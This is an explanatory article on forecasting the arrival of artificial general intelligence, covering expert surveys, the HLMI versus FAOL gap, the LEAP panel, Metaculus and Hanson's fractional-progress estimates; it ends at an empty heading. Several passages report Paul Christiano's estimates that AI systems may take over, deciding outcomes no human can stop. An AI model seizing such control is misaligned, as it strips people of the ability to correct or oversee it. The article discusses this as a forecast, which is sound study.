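# How close is artificial general intelligence? How estimates of the remaining gap become timelines

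## What it means to say that AGI is close

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The main companies in the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build it. Researchers, economists and forecasters have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive, and their answers range from about a year to several centuries. Some of that spread is disagreement about the future, but much of it arises because people use "close" and "far" to mean different things.

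Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in a live interview that some people make the public believe AGI is really close, when "We're actually very far from it" (On With Kara Swisher, *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source*, 2024). He explained what he meant by "very far": "It may not be decades, but it's several years." *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, The Decoder's news report of the same event, adds that he ruled out centuries. Later in the interview, he said AGI was at least five or six years away, more probably ten, and probably longer.

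The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University also thinks that AGI is far away, but on a very different timescale. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he answered a question that the publication Return put to six people: in what year, with 50% confidence, will a machine "match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain"? He answered roughly 2150, at a time when OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 was still news. He already held a similar view in 2019, when he told a research group that human-level AI was "at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away", according to the notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Bergal (2019), who took part in the conversation, remarked that this was much longer than the fifty years or so that AI researchers gave.

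Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with what he called his most important sentence: there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth and that no human, not even a US president, can stop them.

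LeCun and Hanson both say "far", yet LeCun's earliest date, around 2030, is much nearer to Christiano's three years than to Hanson's 2150.

### Targets, timelines and medians

The working definition of AGI leaves the threshold open because forecasters set it in different places. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a test of paid work, whereas Return asked Hanson about every intellectual domain. LeCun dislikes the term itself because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people who offer them. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

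A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is incomplete unless it states a target, meaning the level of ability, cost or use that will count as AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defined each level of AI before giving a probability for it. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and put the chance of it by 2027 at 25%. A commenter combined this with Alexander's separate estimate of how fast such AI would spread through the economy, and got a 1 in 16 chance that it would replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030. One person's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of four depending on whether the target is AI that can do the work or AI that is actually doing it.

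A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, so the fuller form is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible arrival dates and "never". Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by 2033, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2080. The chance that it arrives between 2033 and 2040 is then 50 − 30 = 20%, and the remaining 20% covers arrival after 2080 or never. The median forecast is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here 2040. This means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2040 as to arrive later or never, not that she predicts it will arrive in 2040 itself.

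Hanson's 2150 is a median in this sense. He considers the date very uncertain, but is "pretty sure" that AGI will not come within thirty years, and says he would happily bet on that. If the chance of arrival were the same in every year until AGI came, a median 125 years away would imply about a 15% chance of AGI within thirty years. So either "pretty sure" means something like 85%, or Hanson thinks the annual chance is lower in the early years than in the later ones.

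Many forecasts give some other point on the distribution instead of a median. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports that its author had raised the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A reader can infer only that the author's median falls after 2028. The author also warns that these guesses shift on reflection, which is probably true of most numbers in this field, though few people say so.

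### Four meanings of "close"

In its plainest sense, "close" means that AGI is a few years away. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse collected examples of this use in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, including estimates of three to five years from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two to three years, for very powerful AI, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Even in this sense the word needs a number beside it, since AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, uses "soon" for anything from a few years to decades.

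"Close" can also mean that little work is left. The same AISafety.info article argues that nothing "clear and qualitative" separates current systems from human level, and that if new ideas are needed, a few may be enough. This claim concerns the amount of work remaining and gives no date. People who reject it often cite the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it is easier to make a machine play expert checkers than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the worry that AI developers may have done the easy part first, and that people may overrate it because humans find it hard.

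Other speakers judge closeness by a comparison they often don't mention. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the median date for AGI was 2047, which Hastings-Woodhouse remarks already counted as a long timeline by 2025. It is long compared with Amodei's two or three years. For someone who is 25 in 2026, it falls in the middle of a career, and a government planning its pension system has to plan well past it. Compared with human history, even Hanson's date of 2150 is close, since it is nearer to the present than the first telephone call is. A speaker's standard can also change without anyone saying so. LeCun meant decades when he described AGI as "quite far" off, as reported by Castellanos (2017) in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, but seven years later he used "very far" to mean several years. The economist John Quiggin uses a short-sounding number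 to express disbelief. The subtitle of Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, is "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a joke that depends on readers knowing that people have been predicting fusion power in twenty years for a very long time.

Christiano uses "close" in another sense, to mean that the chance of early arrival is too large to ignore. Patel (2026) pressed him for numbers in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast from the week after the lectures. Christiano gave about one chance in three that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, will exist within a year if developers do not slow down. He described a takeover within the year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". On those figures, most likely neither will happen in the next twelve months. Christiano can consistently still call the outlook dire, because an unlikely event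 can be serious enough to worry about, just as homeowners insure against fire at far lower odds.

One can hold this view even with a rather late median estimate for AGI's arrival. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI which improves itself probably will not set off an explosive rise in ability. The summary of that conversation emphasizes "probably". Hastings-Woodhouse finds the evidence inconclusive on both sides and similarly concludes that the arguments for early arrival are good enough that people should prepare for it.

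Statements of this kind usually carry a condition, which people tend to drop when they repeat them. In Toronto, Christiano made a conditional forecast, calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year, which fits his remark to Patel that the one-year risk at full speed is well above 10%. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covered the lectures under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell", which reads more like a deadline than a conditional forecast.

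LeCun's position in 2024 shows how much two of these meanings can differ, because he thought that AGI required a great deal more work but might be fairly near in years. He told On With Kara Swisher that until researchers find a new set of techniques, "we're not even on a path towards human-level intelligence". As evidence, he said that language models could pass the bar exam, but nobody could build a domestic robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher, because nobody could get a machine to understand the physical world well enough. Yet he allowed that the whole job might take as little as five or six years. His earliest date coincides with the end of the range that Hassabis gave, although listeners put the two men in opposite camps.

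### How a gap becomes a date

Work left turns into years left once a forecaster says how fast the work goes. If the rate of progress is constant, the relation is a division:

years left = remaining gap ÷ rate of progress

The remaining gap is the progress still needed to reach the target, and the rate is how much of it AI developers close in a year. Forecasters can use any unit they can count, such as computing power, missing ideas or points on a test, as long as they use the same one for the gap and the rate. A gap of 10 units closes in 10 ÷ 2 = 5 years at 2 units a year, but in 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 years at 0.01 units a year. Two people who agree about what AI can do today and what it still lacks can therefore differ by 995 years on the date if they assume these two rates.

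Dividing the remaining gap by the rate of progress multiplies the uncertainty in the two estimates. If someone thinks the gap is between 5 and 20 units and the rate is between 1 and 4 units a year, each estimate has a fourfold range. AGI could then be as close as fifteen months (5 ÷ 4) or as far away as twenty years (20 ÷ 1), which is a sixteenfold range. This helps explain why careful forecasters give wide distributions.

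Average timelines can mislead badly. If a forecaster is sure the gap is 10 units but gives even odds to the two rates above, 2 and 0.01, she expects AGI in either 5 years or 1,000, an average of 502.5 years. Anyone who heard only "about five hundred years" would conclude that AGI does not concern them, even though she sees a 50% chance of it arriving within five years.

The rate of progress may not be constant. When it changes, the forecaster has to add up each year's progress until the total equals the gap. If progress starts at 2 units a year and rises by 1 unit each year, the first three years bring 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 units, and the 10-unit gap closes early in the fourth year instead of at the end of the fifth. Some people expect the rate to grow like this once AI speeds up AI research. If progress starts at 2 units and halves every year, the total approaches 4 units and the gap never closes.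 Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the rate could fall because much of recent progress has come from ever larger computing clusters, and a $1 trillion cluster is probably near the limit of what the US economy could sustain. On that argument, if 2030 passes without AGI, the chance of it arriving in any one year starts to drop.

People who disagree about dates may thus disagree about the target, the gap or the rate, and it helps to find out which before arguing. In 2024, LeCun argued that human-level AI was very far off because no robot could load a dishwasher. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), grants that he still unloads his own dishwasher but holds that the "Singularity", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human reach, has already begun, only "wildly unevenly distributed". LeCun's target includes competence in the physical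 world, whereas Aaronson bases his verdict on intellectual work.

Hanson mainly disputes estimates of the gap and the rate. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about striking new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be nearing human thought, and left for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge the gap because they cannot tell by introspection how complex their own minds are. To estimate the rate, he compares what the world economy pays for AI with what it pays for human labour, and finds that AI's share is very low and rising slowly. His experience is a fair reason not to judge the gap by how impressive a demonstration feels, but it cannot show that the demonstrations of the 2020s are like the earlier ones.

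People can accept the direction in which AI is heading and still reject the predicted pace. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety now believe AI will soon automate AI research, then far exceed the best humans, then transform the world, and notes that each of these claims combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Opinions about speed have changed more than opinions about direction. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts recording a video to explain why so many experts had moved their dates back, only for a shift toward earlier dates to be well under way before he could publish it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from dismissing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, as "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in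 two months. A forecast in this field needs to include the date it was made, because "five years" from October 2025 and "five years" from August 2026 may assume quite different gaps.

### What the best models can do in December 2026

The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, they are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale, and Astra is three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Test scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness. The same blogger, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less helpful, and kept working mostly with an older Anthropic model. In software, models finish tasks that take a professional a full day, as Wiblin reported in August, and according to Redwood Research they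 often manage far larger ones when a computer can easily check the result. In mathematics, an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to an announcement on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. AI systems also equal or beat the best human forecasters on the usual kinds of forecasting question, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, though most of these systems are specialised and general models are about six months behind. The forecasting result seems to conflict with LeCun's view, reported in October by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that outside mathematics and software today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, since nobody already knows what will happen next month.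 LeCun's other complaint is more convincing. He says AI still does not understand the physical world well enough for a robot to handle situations outside its training.

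## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast

LeCun's complaint about robots is a reason for a later forecast only if the target includes physical work. The wording of the target can also make a large difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey put two versions of nearly the same question to researchers from this pool. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047, but did not reach 50% for "full automation of labor" (FAOL) until 2116.

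HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, which means that machines meet the same standard for each occupation. For both, Grace's team told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

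Both targets are very demanding. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stressed that "every task" requires far more than most tasks, especially when the machine must be both better and cheaper, and that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. An AI that outperformed every lawyer, programmer and scientist but could not install a kitchen would not count as HLMI.

### Why a 69-year difference is puzzling

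An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one large task. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can therefore do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the researchers put FAOL 69 years later. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave FAOL an even chance of arriving within 100 years.

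Different researchers answered the two questions, 1,714 on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and two random groups of these sizes should hold much the same views.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the answers as respondents gave them, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the statistics did not create it. Respondents who estimated the chance of arrival within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Those who estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

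Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and list several candidates. One is that the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the FAOL question did not. A war or an economic collapse could delay automation, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the whole difference. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, shortly after HLMI passed 50%. If disruption alone accounted for the difference, respondents would be putting the chance of avoiding it at about 20 ÷ 50 = 40%. That implies a chance of around 60% that something will derail science by mid-century, which few AI researchers are likely to believe.

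Another possible explanation, that people count physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks, fits the survey answers poorly. The FAOL group also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The largest categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these are mostly desk work, and the researchers seem to have considered jobs like their own especially hard to automate.

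Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. Language models drafted most of that report, and the human researchers who checked it missed the error. If many respondents made the same mistake, their estimates included decades of delay from regulation, investment and habit, which they had been told to leave out.

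Finally, the HLMI group may not have thought through what "every task" involves. Before giving a date, the FAOL group had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an even harder case. The HLMI group had no such preparation. The survey's answers about single tasks support this explanation. Respondents expected to wait 17 years for a machine that could wire a new house, 22 for one that could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 for one that could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. Twenty-seven years from 2023 is 2050, three years after the HLMI group's date for every task.

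The date for "every task" should be well after the dates for most single tasks, because it depends on the slowest one. If two tasks each have an independent 50% chance of being feasible by 2045, the chance that both are feasible by then is only 25%. Few human workers solve Millennium problems, so HLMI might not require solving them, but the theorem and wiring tasks raise the same difficulty. Most likely, many respondents took "HLMI" to mean "roughly human-level AI" and gave a date for that. If so, 2047 is too early for HLMI as Grace's team defined it, and 2116 may be too late because respondents confused feasibility with adoption.

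Some people reject the premise that tasks and occupations are equivalent. A job includes deciding what to do next and carrying responsibility over months, which a list of separate tasks can miss. This could justify some delay between the two targets, but probably not 69 years, because doing the whole job is also a task.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the number of years within which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which Grace's team calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL), which is the fixed-years framing.

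The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing the probability of arrival by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and picked the pair of numbers that brought the curve closest to the answers. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability of arrival by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the combined forecast is the plain average:

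F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

An average of this kind can differ greatly from a typical respondent's view. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 0%, 2%, 5%, 85% and 98%, the average is 38% but the median is only 5%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because a few respondents give enormous numbers, which pushed the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

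Adamczewski also found that the curves cannot match three points exactly, because they have only two adjustable numbers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. These errors mostly cancel out in the combined forecast, which hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

The choice between the two framings matters much more. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it within 34 years, by 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the headline date of 2047. Adamczewski shows the same effect for a single occupation, retail salesperson. Among people who estimated the chance of automation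 by 2043, the median answer was 50%, but about 85% of those who chose their own year for a 50% chance picked 2043 or earlier. The numbers in the question may pull answers toward them, since a list that runs to 40 or 50 years makes a distant date look normal.

Framing effects can be much larger for very unlikely events. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of 1 in some number and gave examples such as lightning strikes, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's researchers has since argued that this problem is specific to measuring low probabilities. That seems fair, but it is still relevant to forecasts that give a small chance of AGI by next year.

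### How far the researchers disagree

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He gives them equal weight and combines all the answers by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

He argues for merging the two partly because of how people use the survey. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the 2023 results, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other thirteen gave neither. AI Impacts had encouraged this focus on HLMI. *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), its announcement of the previous round, gave a headline figure of 37 years until HLMI and described it as "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions.

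One objection to the 2073 estimate is that nobody was asked the merged question it is based on. If the HLMI group misunderstood "every task" and the FAOL group misunderstood "feasible", combining their answers will not show what either group would say after more thought. Adamczewski concedes part of this. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". But Grace's team had already merged the two framings, whose results differ by 17 years, so it is hard to object to merging in principle.

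His more useful change is to show the spread between individuals. A quarter of respondents gave automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 a 1% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of answers ran from 25% to 100%. Estimates for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few in between. The narrow bands on the original charts show only how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake them for agreement among respondents.

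The researchers underestimate how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset of them how much their view of when HLMI will arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "Not much" and 10% said "A lot".

The people who chose to answer could have skewed the result. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a response rate of 15%, from 18,459 working email addresses. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and respondents were paid, which should have drawn in people with no strong views. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a perfectly representative sample would probably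 have given a slightly earlier date, though this bias is small compared with the effects of wording.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. It has since released them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The shift toward earlier dates is unsurprising, since the HLMI date had already moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The delay is a weakness because the researchers' opinions were at least ten months old when the results came out.

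### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

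LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes the target as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a stricter standard of skill, so even the institute has trouble keeping its definition fixed.)

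The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will judge such AI to exist before 2100. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to include it puts the experts' probability of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. This is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2047 at about 40% too.

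LEAP's target is easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work and allows a high price and failure on a tenth of the tasks. Yet LEAP's experts gave a date three years later than the HLMI date, even though they answered two and a half years after the HLMI survey, when AI had progressed a great deal. The definition cannot explain the later date, but the surveys also differ in other ways. LEAP draws on a wider range of professions than the AI Impacts survey, and the institute reports the median expert's answer, whereas Grace's team averaged everyone's curves. The institute also asked, unusually, for the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

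The institute asks questions in this form because nobody can test an AI in every office job, and a later vote by the panel lets it score the forecasts. In a related question in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it will both answer 30%. The critic compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A sensible forecaster would answer close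 to 0% or 100%, and neither number is her estimate of the chance of an eruption.

One of the report's authors, speaking in a personal capacity, defended the method, mainly because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts, but agreed that the presentation needed improvement. By early December 2025, the institute had reworded the result to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

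The AGI question of 2026 avoids this mistake, because panelists gave an actual probability that a majority will agree. Their answers are still forecasts of opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to agree that it has arrived should answer 2045. Such a delay is quite likely, given how much people disagree about the AI they already have. The critic considered the "slow" scenario close to AGI, whereas the report's author replied that some people thought it had already happened. LEAP's dates are therefore best read as dates when AGI will be recognised, which may be some years after it arrives.

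### Metaculus and the forecasters who expect 2030

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines AGI through specific tests, which avoids the need for a vote. Its "weak" version requires a single system to pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, score well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "strong" version requires a longer Turing test, high scores on knowledge and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for such targets, once fifty years, had shortened to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even where the target includes robotics.

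Anyone can check whether an AI has passed a list of tests, but the list may not match what people care about. A system could pass every "weak" test and still be unable to do a job. An AI that had replaced most office workers would fail the "strong" version if it could not build the car.

These narrower targets may not explain the early Metaculus dates, since forecasters elsewhere have given a similar date for a much harder target. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the 2025 round had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The organisers call this target HLMI, a name AI Impacts also uses for a target that includes physical tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran more than a decade ago, set a far lower bar than either, defining HLMI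 as AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

The AI Futures Project's median is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, perhaps partly because the project's definition leaves out physical work. But LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work, and its experts said 2050. People who take part in AI forecasting exercises probably follow the field closely and may expect faster progress than most researchers do. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with the same training and data often reach very different dates even when they agree on a definition.

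Of the main forecasts in the table, only the HLMI and FAOL rows from Grace and colleagues compare random groups from one population, so the difference between them isolates the effect of how the target is worded and introduced. Differences between other rows also reflect who answered, when, and how the organisers combined the answers.

| Source | What counts as AGI | Respondents | Date asked | Median |
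|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Adamczewski | HLMI and FAOL merged with equal weight | The same researchers | October 2023 | 2073 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
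| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Participants in a forecasting exercise | 2025 round | 2030 |
| Sarma and colleagues, on Metaculus | AI passes a fixed list of tests ("weak" and "strong" versions) | Metaculus users | About 2025 | About 2030 |

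## Estimating the gap as a fraction of the path already covered

Robin Hanson would rather ask an AI researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years how far the field has come in that time. He thinks surveys are wrong to ask researchers for a date. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he granted that researchers tend to say forty or fifty years, but argued that nobody should believe them, because people thinking about something broad and distant rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. In the same way, someone can feel sure of a happy marriage but unsure about next week.

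Hanson first made such an estimate himself. His 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate* describes how he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI about two decades after his own research in the area. After listening to the talks, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met at workshops and private events the same question, and added their answers to the post.

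To turn a share into a date, he assumes that progress continues at the same average rate. If a field covers a share f of the path in 20 years, the whole path takes 20 ÷ f years, of which 20 have already passed:

years left = 20 ÷ f − 20

A share of 10% gives 200 − 20 = 180 more years, 5% gives 380, and 1% gives 1,980. When the share is small, the result is extremely sensitive to it. Lowering the share from 10% to 5% moves the date back by two centuries, and hardly anyone can tell from experience which of those shares of the path a field has covered.

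### Two surveys with very different answers

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers Hanson collected, which vary widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping below 1%. Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand, which works out at more than 3,980 further years. At the other extreme, Boi Faltings said programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that fit a set of rules, as in a timetable) had passed human ability twenty years before.

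AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated the answers of about 15 experts and found a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer from 2012, such as Mitchell's, gives the same figure, because it implies a wait of 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

AI Impacts had put a similar question to machine learning researchers in its 2016 survey. Respondents gave the area they had worked in longest and their years in it. They then estimated what fraction of the progress needed for software to do the area's tasks about as well as people had been made since they started. Each person's years in the area, n, replaced the fixed twenty years, so the formula became n ÷ f − n. An answer of 15% from a researcher with five years in an area would imply 33 − 5 = 28 more years from 2016, or 24 from 2020.

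AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those that put an area at 100% or beyond. The median was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Four of the 107 answers implied more than 1,000 years.

The 36-year estimate is the same as the median answer when the survey asked directly how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI. The match is probably luck, because other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results. The fractional answers are also inconsistent with each other. Researchers who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, while those who named a narrow area such as robotics implied 44. If human-level performance in machine learning as a whole includes human-level performance in each of its parts, the whole cannot reach that level 12 years before a typical part.

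### Why experience lengthens the estimate

When Hanson saw the 2016 result, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts filter its respondents the same way. The estimated wait turned out to rise steeply with respondents' experience.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years |
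| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| Hanson's survey, 20 years or more | About 15 | 372 years |

Eight people is such a small sample that a couple of different answers could have changed the figure of 142 substantially. But the 38 people with ten or more years of experience show the same pattern, and they gave three of the four answers above 1,000 years. Experience explains only part of the difference between the surveys. Some of the rest may come from the subjects covered, since Hanson asked about areas such as knowledge representation and analogical reasoning that the machine learning researchers did not mention.

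Hanson's explanation is that veterans know more. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that a newcomer sees AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and concludes that human-level AI is nearly here. A veteran can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most problems.

AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that most of the progress was recent. Newcomers would then be reporting the average speed of a few good years, while veterans would be including the slow years before them. This probably explains some of the effect, but the speedup would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Counted from 2016, the median wait was 28 years for researchers with under ten years' experience and 146 years for those with at least twenty, a ratio of about five. If the rate of progress had doubled every ten years, a researcher with twenty years' experience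 would estimate a wait only about 1.6 times as long as a researcher with five. Even if there had been no progress before the newcomer arrived, the ratio would be four.

People may also give much the same percentage however long they have worked in a field. "About 15%" is a natural answer for anyone who thinks there has been real progress but most of the work remains. That answer implies a wait of 24 years from 2020 if the respondent has five years' experience, and 143 years if the respondent has 26. These figures almost exactly match the medians for the least and most experienced groups. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the formula could produce the whole pattern even if veterans and newcomers agreed on how much work was left.

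### If progress is speeding up

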